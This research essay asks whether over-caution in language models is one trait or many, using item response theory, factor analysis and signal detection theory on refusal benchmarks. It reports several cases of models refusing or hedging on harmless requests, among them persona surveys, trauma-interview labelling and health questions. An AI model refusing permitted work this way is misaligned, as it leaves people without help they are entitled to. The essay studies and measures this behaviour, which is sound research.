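# Is over-caution in language models one trait or many?

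## What over-caution is and how a single trait would show itself

Over-caution in a language model is the tendency to refuse harmless requests, or to answer them with so many warnings and qualifications that the answer is much less useful. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to turn down requests that could help someone do harm, and this training can go too far. A model trained not to explain how to kill people may also decline a question about a video game. People complain of over-caution about sex, politics, violence, medicine and many other subjects. These complaints may all reflect one trait, a general level of caution that affects a model's answers on any sensitive subject. They may also reflect several traits with separate causes, in which case making a model less cautious about sex would leave it just as evasive about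 elections.

Statisticians have a fairly exact idea of what it means for many behaviours to express one trait, and it leads to predictions that test results can contradict. To apply it to language models, we first need to define over-cautious behaviours precisely enough to count them.

### Refusal, over-refusal and hedging

A refusal is a reply that declines the whole request or its main part, judged by the reply's content rather than its tone. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies replies this way because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or silently swap the request for a tamer one. A reply that only offers something else is also a refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, counts it as a full refusal when a model suggests decorating a piñata to a user who wanted to smash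 one. Other replies are harder to place. When asked for good ways of killing time at an airport, one model declined to promote harmful activities and then listed pastimes. *XSTest* calls this a partial refusal, but judged by its content it is an answer with a needless disclaimer.

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a large set of such requests, uses the definition common among developers, which is that the model declines although "a safe and plausible answer is possible". *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) restricts the term to harmless requests that superficially resemble malicious ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) extends it to any benign task, even one that involves harmful text, so a model that refuses to translate a harmful, violent passage has over-refused.

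Hedging means answering with qualifications, disclaimers or a withheld judgement. *Clash of Languages* (2026) rates hedging in political answers on a scale from 1 (a direct argument with no caveats) to 5 (the reader can hardly make out a position). Hedging is often right, as when a doctor states the limits of a diagnosis, and it becomes over-caution only when the qualification serves no purpose. The table gives a harmless request from each of three domains. The violent-sounding one comes from XSTest, and the other two are invented.

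| Domain | Harmless request | Over-refusal | Needless hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual health | How soon after sex can a chlamydia test give a reliable result? | Declines to discuss sexual matters and suggests a doctor | Gives the interval between several warnings about casual sex |
| Politics | What are the main arguments for and against rent control? | Declines to discuss a political subject | Lists the arguments, but qualifies each until neither side has a case |
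| Violence | How do I kill someone in Call of Duty? | Declines to explain how to kill | Explains the game after a paragraph on real violence |

Researchers encounter over-caution in their own work. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) describes a study in which models filled in a survey about abortion while playing women of various backgrounds. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, refused to play between 8 and 10 percent of the 627 personas in each run. One of its stated reasons was that it could not "create content that promotes or condones abortion". No other model in the study refused outright. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes an attempt to have models label themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence, some of which dealt with sexual risk. The models declined 44 percent of the requests on average, although the prompts stated that researchers were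 asking. Violence, sex and race all triggered refusals, often in the same interview, which is why test designers prefer short prompts from one domain.

Some measurement scales define hedging as a mild form of refusal, so researchers cannot use them to test whether the models that hedge most also refuse most. For example, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades the severity of refusals from 1 to 5 and puts hedging at grade 2, together with refusals that offer a useful alternative.

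Needless caution is also harder to identify on political topics. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, lists wishy-washy answers, excessive disclaimers and refusals over unlikely harms among the faults to avoid. Yet Anthropic also wants Claude, by default, not to share any opinion it has on abortion. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts a political refusal as a fault only if the company's rulebook for its models does not validly justify it. The same withheld opinion can therefore be over-caution by one standard and good conduct by another, so a model's political score partly measures how far its developer agrees with whoever wrote the test.

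### From replies to trait levels

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. The evaluator sends every prompt to every model, and a judge, which may be a keyword search or another language model, labels each reply 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. These labels form the response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, built a response matrix from 192 models and 5,255 prompts. They then removed prompts without usable answers, as well as prompts that all models passed or all failed, since prompts with identical scores can't be used to distinguish between models.

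A model passes a harmless prompt by answering it and a harmful prompt by refusing it, so a model that refuses everything fails every harmless prompt and passes every harmful one. Researchers use the term "refusal strictness" for a model's readiness to refuse requests, whether or not they are harmful. This one trait can make scores on harmless and harmful prompts move in opposite directions. All prompts in the examples below are harmless, so a pass always means the model answered.

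The simplest summary of a model's row is its share of passes. That share treats all prompts as equal, though some trip up only the most nervous models and others trip up nearly all. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for aptitude tests, takes the differences into account. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a certain model passes a certain prompt as

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

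θ (theta) is the model's level on the latent trait, the unobserved quantity the test is meant to measure. With harmless prompts, the trait is willingness to answer, so an over-cautious model has a low θ. The prompt's difficulty b is the trait level at which a model has an even chance of passing, and its discrimination a is how sharply the chance rises around that level. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. By convention, the average model has a θ of about 0, and one unit is one standard deviation.

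Suppose a model has θ = 0.5 and a prompt has b = 1 and a = 2. Then a(θ − b) = −1, so the model answers with probability σ(−1) = 1/(1 + 2.718) = 0.27. A less cautious model with θ = 1.5 answers with probability 0.73. If the prompt's discrimination a were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.44 and 0.56, and the prompt would hardly distinguish the models.

Software estimates θ, a and b by searching for the values that make the observed ones and zeros most probable, but the estimates can be unreliable when there are few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. In the other half, those prompts showed only 38 percent of the discrimination estimated from the first. The figure rose to 76 percent when the researchers added priors, which are assumptions that pull extreme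 estimates towards ordinary values.

Using a single θ for all prompts assumes that over-caution is a single trait. An analyst can leave the number of traits open by estimating a separate θ for each domain and then checking how these levels vary together across models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do this with whole benchmarks instead of domains. They also fit a version of IRT in which each model has several trait levels and each prompt has a separate discrimination for each trait. The first approach, comparing separately estimated levels, leads to factor analysis.

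### Factor analysis and three candidate structures

Two scores correlate when models that are high on one tend to be high on the other. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, trace the next step to the psychologist Charles Spearman. He found in 1904 that pupils' marks in classics, French, English and mathematics rose and fell together, and he argued that one common factor, plus a separate skill for each subject, would account for it. In symbols, with every quantity scaled to a standard deviation of 1:

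score in domain i = λᵢF + eᵢ

F is the factor, and each model has some level of it. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly domain i depends on F. The remainder eᵢ combines whatever is specific to the domain with measurement error, and is unrelated to F or to the other domains' remainders. Two domains therefore share only F, so their correlation equals the product of their loadings, rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ. A loading of 0.9 means that F accounts for 0.9² = 81 percent of the variation between models in that domain.

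If over-caution is one trait, this equation fully accounts for the link between a model's reluctance about sex and its reluctance about politics. Once we know F, the score for sex does not improve our prediction of the score for politics.

The obvious alternative to a single trait is several correlated factors. The domains fall into groups, each with its own factor, and the factors correlate at φ (phi). Two domains in the same group still correlate at λᵢλⱼ, but two from different groups correlate less, at λᵢλⱼφ. The factors merge into one at φ = 1 and are uncorrelated at φ = 0, so "one trait or many" is partly a matter of degree.

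A third possibility keeps a general factor and adds specific ones. *Examining the Structure of Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale with Chinese Population*, a psychological study, sets out this bifactor model, which for over-caution would read

score in domain i = αᵢG + bᵢS + eᵢ

where G is a general factor that affects every domain and S is a specific factor that affects only i's group. (The bᵢ here is a loading, not the difficulty of a prompt.) Analysts usually require S to be uncorrelated with G, so that S holds only what the general factor leaves over. Each score then has two loadings, as *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* explains in the setting of language tests. A model could be jumpy in general and have an extra aversion to sex on top.

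Choosing between these structures takes care. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students*, a study of a burnout questionnaire, warns that a set of correlated factors can fit the data well and still hide a strong general factor, and that questions with parallel wording can produce a factor of their own. Prompt wording could easily have the same effect in refusal data. If one team wrote all the medical prompts from a template and another collected the political ones from real users, two factors might reflect two styles of prompt. A judge that mistakes every offer of an alternative for a refusal will instead create a false general factor, because it will lower the scores of the same models in all domains.

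### A worked example with four domains

Suppose a single factor accounts for the correlations among four scores, with invented loadings of 0.9 for sexual requests (domain 1), 0.8 for violent-sounding ones (2), 0.7 for medical ones (3) and 0.6 for political ones (4). Each of the six correlations is then the product of two loadings. The right-hand column shows the same correlations with one changed.

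| Pair of domains | Correlation under one factor | Altered case |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual and violent (r12) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Sexual and medical (r13) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Sexual and political (r14) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Violent and medical (r23) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Violent and political (r24) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Medical and political (r34) | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Under one factor, r12 · r34 = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.302, r13 · r24 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.302, and the remaining way of pairing off the domains, r14 · r23, also gives 0.302. The products are equal because each contains the same four loadings exactly once. Statisticians call these equalities tetrad constraints. They hold for any loadings, so an analyst can check them without knowing the loadings.

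If medical and political caution instead correlate at 0.70, the product r12 · r34 rises to 0.504 while the other two stay at 0.302, and no set of four loadings can reproduce the table. A second factor has to account for something that medical and political scores share and that sexual and violent scores lack, perhaps a reluctance to give advice or take a position. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), when one latent cause lies behind two of the scores and another behind the other two, exactly one of the three equalities between these products holds. Here it is r13 · r24 = r14 · r23.

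The table cannot settle what kind of second factor is present, because two different accounts reproduce the altered column exactly. In the first, two traits tend to go together. They are factors with a correlation of 0.77, one with loadings of 0.90 and 0.80 and the other with loadings of 0.90 and 0.77. The second account has a single broad trait with a local addition. A general factor keeps the original four loadings, and the medical and political scores each also load 0.53 on a specific factor, because 0.42 + 0.53² comes to 0.70. The two accounts have different implications for how to retrain a model, but they cannot be distinguished with four scores.

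Three domains are too few to test even a single factor, because there are only three correlations and the factor has three loadings to fit them with. If r12 stays at 0.72 and r13 at 0.63 but r23 drops from 0.56 to 0.50, loadings of about 0.95, 0.76 and 0.66 fit perfectly. A single factor can fit any three correlations, apart from extreme cases that would require a loading above 1. Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant (2008), in *Algebraic Factor Analysis*, show that a model with p scores and m factors imposes (p − m)(p − m − 1)/2 − m independent equalities on the correlations, or none if that number is negative. Three scores and one factor give 0. Four scores and one factor give 2, because the third tetrad equality follows from the other two. A two-factor model imposes no equalities until there are five scores.

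The test cannot detect a separate trait that only one score measures. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* also shows that all three equalities hold when one latent cause lies behind three scores and a different one lies behind the fourth, however the two causes are related. If political caution were a separate trait, a study with a single political score would still find that one factor fits. Detecting it takes at least two political scores, such as one for questions about elections and another for questions about abortion.

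The equalities can also fail when only one trait is at work, because they assume that every score rises linearly with the trait. Ying and colleagues give an example in which two of the four scores depend on both the trait and its square, so the products differ even though nothing else connects the scores. Raw refusal rates can cause the same problem because they must stay between 0 and 100 percent, so their relation to any trait must bend near those limits. IRT trait levels have no such limits, which is a good reason to estimate them first and then correlate them.

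The products never match exactly in real data, because correlations estimated from a limited number of models are only approximate. Drton and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to divide the difference between two products by its estimated standard error and reject the single factor if the result is too large to be due to chance. Their derivation assumes that test-takers are independent of one another. Language models fit that assumption badly because many come from the same developer and are closely related, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred independent test-takers would.

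### Average rates and correlations

Suppose that every model refuses harmless sexual requests far more often than harmless medical ones. It is tempting to conclude that sexual caution is a separate trait, but the conclusion does not follow. These are invented refusal rates for four models, in percent:

| Model | Medical | Sexual | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 33 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 35 | 9 |
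| C | 7 | 37 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 39 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 36 | 6 |

The rate for sexual topics is 30 points above the rate for medical topics in every model, so the two correlate perfectly. The political and medical rates have the same average, but their correlation is zero. Politics is therefore the domain that varies separately from the other two, even though sex is the one with a different average.

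Factor analysis uses only how scores vary around their averages. Drton and colleagues prove this for the standard model, in which the averages can take any values without affecting the number of factors. In IRT, the same gap appears as a difference in prompt difficulty, so sexual prompts have a higher b and each model's θ doesn't change. Averages matter in one indirect way. If every model refused every sexual prompt, there would be no variation to correlate, and we couldn't tell from the data whether sexual caution belongs with the rest.

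A developer can still use a ranking of subjects by refusal rate to decide where to start, but not to predict whether work on the worst subject will help with the others.

### Differences between models and mechanisms within one

A factor summarises how models differ from one another and need not correspond to anything inside any of them. For example, every developer might prepare four separate sets of training examples, one for each domain, and each model might come out with four unconnected habits. If careful companies made all four sets strict and relaxed companies made all four lenient, the scores would correlate across models and the analysis would produce a strong general factor. That factor would reflect company policy, and retraining a model on sexual questions would not change how it handles political ones.

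The reverse can also happen. All models might pass every doubtful request through a single internal mechanism that is equally sensitive in each model. Because the mechanism would not differ between models, it would produce no correlation and no factor, however much it affected each model's behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are careful on this point and describe their factor names as "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs".

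Evidence about mechanisms has to come from studying individual models. One method is to look for refusal directions, which are patterns of internal activity that separate the requests a model refuses from those it answers. Another is to change a model's caution in one domain and then measure its caution in others. A general factor across many models makes a shared mechanism somewhat more plausible, because a shared mechanism that varies in strength between models could produce one. But the same factor could appear if some companies made their models strict in every domain and others made theirs lenient, and correlations between models can't distinguish the two explanations.

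## Comparing models across safety benchmarks

A study that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released in August 2026 comes closest to a large test of these structures. Two of its four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. The researchers set out to learn what safety benchmarks measure, not to compare domains. But they gave the same models both harmful and harmless requests, and found that models that refuse more of the harmful ones usually refuse more of the harmless ones too.

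### Eight benchmarks and 134 models

The researchers scored replies to each benchmark with the judge its makers prescribe. The last column of the table shows which factor each benchmark belonged to.

| Benchmark | A model passes by | Judge | Prompts | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
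| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Similarity program | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
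| Health-ORSC | Not stated | String matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether models still behave safely when the style of a request changes. In string matching, a program searches each reply for stock refusal phrases.

Of the 192 models, 169 gave complete responses on all eight benchmarks. A judge failed to score at least one reply from 35 of these, which left 134 for the factor analysis. The researchers estimated a separate trait level for each model on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis that allowed the factors to correlate.

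A sample of 134 models is large for language model research but small for psychology. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmark data often differ from the kind of human test data that statisticians designed the standard methods for. The models are also far from independent, since 36 of the original 192 come from one developer, Alibaba.

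### How many factors the data support

One factor accounts for 47 percent of the variation in the eight trait levels, two account for 69 percent and three for 77 percent. An extra factor always accounts for more, so the researchers also measured how well each solution reproduces the observed correlations. One measure is the root mean square error of approximation:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df(N − 1)))

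Here χ² is the total misfit, df is the number of equalities that the solution imposes on the correlations, and N is the number of models. Chance alone produces a χ² of about df, so a correct solution has an RMSEA near 0, and analysts usually accept values below 0.06 as a close fit. The one-factor solution imposes 20 equalities on the correlations among eight scores. Its RMSEA was 0.32, which corresponds to a χ² of about 290, compared with the 20 or so expected by chance.

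The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much of the excess misfit of a baseline model, in which the eight scores are unrelated, is removed by adding the factors, as a share of the total. The usual minimum for a good fit is 0.95. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three.

Other criteria support the third factor less strongly. RMSEA stayed at or above 0.06 regardless of the number of factors, a known problem with so few scores. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is stronger than its counterpart in random data. One version kept three factors and another kept two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" factors as the robust conclusion and use the three-factor solution to describe the data.

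They also checked the result by fitting one to four traits directly to the replies to 5,055 individual prompts, without the intermediate step of eight trait levels. To guard against overfitting, they estimated the properties of the prompts from four fifths of the models and calculated how probable the remaining models' replies were. The logarithm of that probability is the held-out log-likelihood, and values closer to zero are better. The third column converts it into an average probability per reply.

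| Traits | Held-out log-likelihood | Average probability per reply | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | 0.660 | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 0.674 | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 0.681 | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 0.684 | 582,976 |

The second trait brings the largest gain, the third about half as much, and the fourth very little. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures fit to all the data and adds a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower values are better, and BIC is lowest with two traits. The held-out test probably overstates the benefit of extra traits somewhat, because many held-out models are closely related to models used for estimation.

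Over-caution could still be a single trait even though a single factor was rejected for the whole set of benchmarks, because some of them measure other things. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the factor it helps define, truthfulness, has a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness. "Truthfulness" is a loose name for this factor, because the other benchmark that defines it, Do-Not-Answer, consists of requests that a model should refuse.

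### One axis for harmful and harmless requests

Refusal strictness is the factor most directly related to over-caution. Trait levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models in nearly the same way. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77, which means that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. The pattern already appears when the researchers fit a single trait to all the individual prompts, with average loadings of 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

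Cui and colleagues, who built OR-Bench, found the same pattern in an older set of 32 models. Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Mislabelled prompts could account for part of the relation. Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones, then had three other models vote on whether the results were safe. They calculated that up to about 1.8 percent of the approved prompts could still be harmful. In a collection of 80,000, that would be as many as 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. They filled that subset with prompts that several of the largest and newest models refused, and harmful prompts are the most likely to be refused. Unless a later check removed the harmful prompts, rightly refusing them counts against a model on OR-Bench-Hard, even though the same behaviour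 counts in its favour on HarmBench.

The relation also depends on how borderline the harmless prompts are. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a care robot, with both harmful and benign instructions. The rate at which models carried out harmful instructions had almost no correlation with the rate at which they refused benign ones (−0.099). But the benign instructions were easy, with models refusing 11.9 percent of them on average and 44 of the 72 models refusing fewer than 10 percent. Strict and lenient models can both accept a clearly harmless request, so easy prompts reveal little about strictness.

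### Threshold and discernment

A model can refuse many harmful requests for two reasons. It may be good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may be quick to refuse anything that looks doubtful. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Suppose that every request appears dangerous to some degree, that harmful requests appear more dangerous on average, and that the model refuses whatever lies above a threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply this idea to refusals with two formulas:

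d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The distance between the two kinds of request is d′ (d-prime), a measure of how well the model's refusals separate them. The position of the refusal threshold is c, which is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two kinds and negative when the model refuses more readily.

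Here are three invented models:

| Model | d′ | c | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 81% |
| Lenient | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 81% |
| Discerning | 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% | 93% |

For the strict model, z(0.93) is about 1.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. Their difference gives d′ = 2, and minus half their sum gives c = −0.5. The strict and lenient models distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well and differ only in their threshold for refusing. The discerning model refuses as many harmful requests as the strict one and as few harmless requests as the lenient one.

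If models differed only in their threshold, c, their scores on harmful and harmless prompts would have a perfect negative correlation. If they differed only in d′, the correlation would be perfectly positive, because a more discerning model does better on both. In z units, the score on harmful prompts is d′/2 − c and the score on harmless prompts is d′/2 + c. If c and d′ are unrelated across models, a correlation of r between the two scores means that thresholds account for (1 − r)/2 of the variation in each. Given the observed correlations of −0.67 to −0.77, thresholds would then account for roughly 85 percent. This estimate is rough because it ignores measurement error and treats the prompts of different benchmarks as equally hard to classify.

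The selection of prompts raises the figure. OR-Bench-Hard leaves out requests that leading models easily recognise as harmless, which limits how much models can differ in discernment. Gupta and Tanwisuth used HarmBench and XSTest, which contain more clear-cut requests, and found large differences in both quantities. Among the open models in their study, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02.

Their main experiment tested 13 models with 72 system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Every model refused more readily under prompts that put refusing unsafe requests first (average c of 0.30) than under prompts that put answering first (0.55). At a typical d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals from 74 to 82 percent of harmful requests and from 4 to 7 percent of harmless ones. More explicit instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, while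 d′ stayed at about 2.4.

A human rater agreed with the judge's labels on only 72 of 105 replies, and the three most advanced models answered only 28 to 30 requests each. Still, the effect on the threshold was larger than that on d′ in every subset the researchers tried.

An older result fits the same account. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, an early OpenAI model, refused 62 percent of toxic prompts and 12.7 percent of the harmless ones in the hard subset. A system prompt that asked it to be safe as well as helpful raised these rates by around 35 and 55 percent. If those are percentage points, the new rates are about 97 and 68 percent. The model's c then falls from 0.4 to −1.2, which means it became far stricter, while d′ stays at about 1.4, which means it got no better at recognising harm.

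These experiments show that the threshold can move within a single model. The researchers pooled the topics, so we can't tell whether it moves equally for sex, politics and medicine.

A model can refuse a harmless request because it misunderstands it, as well as because its threshold is strict. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis by the non-profit research institute Ai2, fitted several traits at once to the answers of 100 models on 16 benchmarks, six of which tested reasoning. It found two traits, safety and general reasoning. In WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts, success on the harmful ones correlated mainly with safety, while success on the harmless ones correlated more with reasoning. XSTest, which also contains both kinds, correlated about equally with both traits. The score on harmless prompts depends on d′ as well as c, so a low score can reflect poor understanding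 as well as strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks, so they could not separate the two in this way. The models in Ai2's analysis all date from March 2025 or earlier, and weak reasoning may account for fewer needless refusals in newer models.

### Why an average hides strictness

The strict and lenient models in the invented example have the same average pass rate, 81 percent, although the strict one refuses more than four times as many harmless requests. Averaging adds d′/2 − c to d′/2 + c, so the threshold c cancels. Such a balanced average is a fair measure of discernment but contains almost no information about over-caution.

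Benchmark collections seldom balance tests that reward refusing with tests that reward answering. Most of the eight benchmarks here reward refusing and OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering, so a model can raise its plain average by refusing more of everything. Averaging still cancels some of the differences in strictness between models, because OR-Bench-Hard scores strictness in the opposite direction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to recover the resulting ranking of models from 25 well-chosen prompts. The recovered ranking correlated with the full one at 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that a high value meant strictness on all three benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.96.

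A plain average of the three scores puts the models so close together that small errors can reorder them, because two of the three correlations between the benchmarks are negative. If each score has a variance of 1, the variance of the average is (3 + 2(0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67))/9, or 0.21. Reversing the score that correlates negatively with the other two makes all three correlations positive and raises the variance to 0.85.

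Leaving out harmless prompts altogether creates a different problem, because a strict model and a discerning one can then be impossible to tell apart. In the invented example, both refuse 93 percent of harmful requests. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted separate IRT models to six safety benchmarks, none devoted to over-refusal, and called the resulting trait "latent safety ability". On Anthropic's Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95 percent, but their estimated trait levels still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of that spread may reflect strictness.

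Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that caution can easily pass for safety. On every prompt, they told models that they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution, which raised trait levels on HarmBench by a median of about 1.7 standard deviations.

### String matching and the third factor

AdvBench and Health-ORSC define the third factor, which the researchers call contextual harm. Trait levels on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.58, and the factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. Health-ORSC is the only one of the eight benchmarks confined to a single domain, health, but AdvBench is a general collection of harmful requests, so a shared medical subject cannot explain why the two belong together. The factor is therefore not evidence that medical caution is a separate trait, as a factor specific to health would be.

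The two benchmarks share a scoring method that no other benchmark in the set uses. The third factor may therefore partly reflect string matching, an explanation that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains at least one phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This procedure misclassifies replies that apologise and then give the dangerous instructions, as well as refusals that use none of the listed phrases. If some developers' models use stock phrases more than others, their scores on both benchmarks will shift for reasons unrelated to harm.

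*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such errors can be large. It tested 30 models on harmless health requests and counted refusals by keyword. On the hardest thousand prompts, Alibaba's Qwen-Max appeared to refuse only 0.1 percent. Yet when a language model judged the content of the replies, only about 70 percent gave a partial or full answer. Many of the other replies apparently contained no refusal keyword but still didn't help. GPT-5 had high rates of both keyword refusals and useful answers, so some of its "refusals" may have contained an answer.

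It is also unclear what counts as a pass on Health-ORSC. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark mainly from harmless prompts, which a good model should answer. If answering counted as a pass, a strict model would do well on AdvBench and badly on Health-ORSC, so scores on the two should correlate negatively, as they do for HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, but they correlate positively. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not state which 200 prompts they used or whether refusing them counts as a pass. If it does, models that use many stock phrases would score high on both benchmarks, which is the pattern they found. They also note that AdvBench and Health-ORSC lack the trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard that the strictness benchmarks show. That would be odd if these two benchmarks measured only readiness to refuse.

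Some evidence suggests that the scoring method matters less. Cui and colleagues compared keyword matching with GPT-4's judgements and found discrepancies of only 2.4 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 and 1.2 percent for Llama-3-70b. Those are older models, though, and Zhang and colleagues observe that recent ones increasingly avoid outright refusals, which makes matching against a fixed list of phrases less reliable. The factors also don't always follow the scoring method, since TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer fall under the same factor despite using different judges.

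Rescoring the existing HarmBench replies with string matching instead of the usual judge could show whether the scoring method contributes to the third factor. If HarmBench then moved closer to AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the scoring method would explain at least part of the factor. Until someone tries this, the third factor is weak evidence for a separate kind of caution, medical or otherwise.

### A single score for over-refusal

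OR-Bench-Hard includes sexual, violent and other categories of request, but the factor analysis uses one trait level per model for all of them, so the study cannot show whether over-refusal splits into separate traits by domain. The analysis of individual prompts could have revealed such a split, but the researchers report its loadings as averages for whole benchmarks, which would hide any difference between the sexual and violent prompts within OR-Bench-Hard.

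Separate traits can produce exactly the same refusal-strictness axis as one general trait, so the axis does not by itself show that a general trait exists. Suppose that four models each have one threshold for sexual requests and another for violent ones, and that the two thresholds are unrelated. Each threshold is either the strict or the lenient one from the earlier example, and half the prompts in each benchmark are sexual and half are violent.

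| Model | Sexual requests | Violent requests | Refuses harmful, overall | Refuses harmless, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strict | Strict | 93% | 31% |
| B | Strict | Lenient | 81% | 19% |
| C | Lenient | Strict | 81% | 19% |
| D | Lenient | Lenient | 69% | 7% |

Across these models, caution about sex does not correlate with caution about violence. But the overall refusal rate for harmful requests correlates perfectly with the rate for harmless ones, because both depend on the same average of two thresholds. A benchmark that mixes domains combines the separate traits before the analysis begins.

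The negative correlation between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is therefore good evidence that needless and justified refusals share a cause within each domain, but it does not show whether the domains share a cause. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could estimate a separate trait level for each OR-Bench-Hard category and correlate those levels across models. Models B and C would then look very different, although their overall scores are identical.

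## Comparing models across kinds of harmful request

Two studies distinguished between kinds of request and reached contradictory conclusions. In May 2026, Zhang, Patel and colleagues reported in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that a single latent trait accounts for most of the differences in safety between models. That October, Stewart, Botter and colleagues reported in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that a single trait cannot account for models' replies to HarmBench. Both teams used harmful requests, which a model passed by refusing, so their results bear on over-refusal only indirectly. But they show how far a model's readiness to refuse depends on what the user asks for.

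### A dominant trait in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues studied why models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts translated into nine other languages. Its 18 harm categories include adult content, violence, self-harm and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested 16 models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They ran most models at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten replies to every prompt from each configuration. GPT-5.2 labelled each of the 1.9 million replies safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300, one human rater agreed with 93 percent of the labels and another with 97 percent.

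Zhang and colleagues compared eigenvalues to test whether one trait would be enough to explain how models differ. When scores correlate, much of the variation between models lies along a few axes, each a weighted combination of the scores. An eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one axis. If models differ mainly in one trait, the largest eigenvalue is several times the next largest. The researchers required a ratio of at least 3 and found 7.37. They also report a Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure of 0.942 out of 1, which indicates whether the scores share enough variation for factor analysis to be worthwhile, but not how many factors there are.

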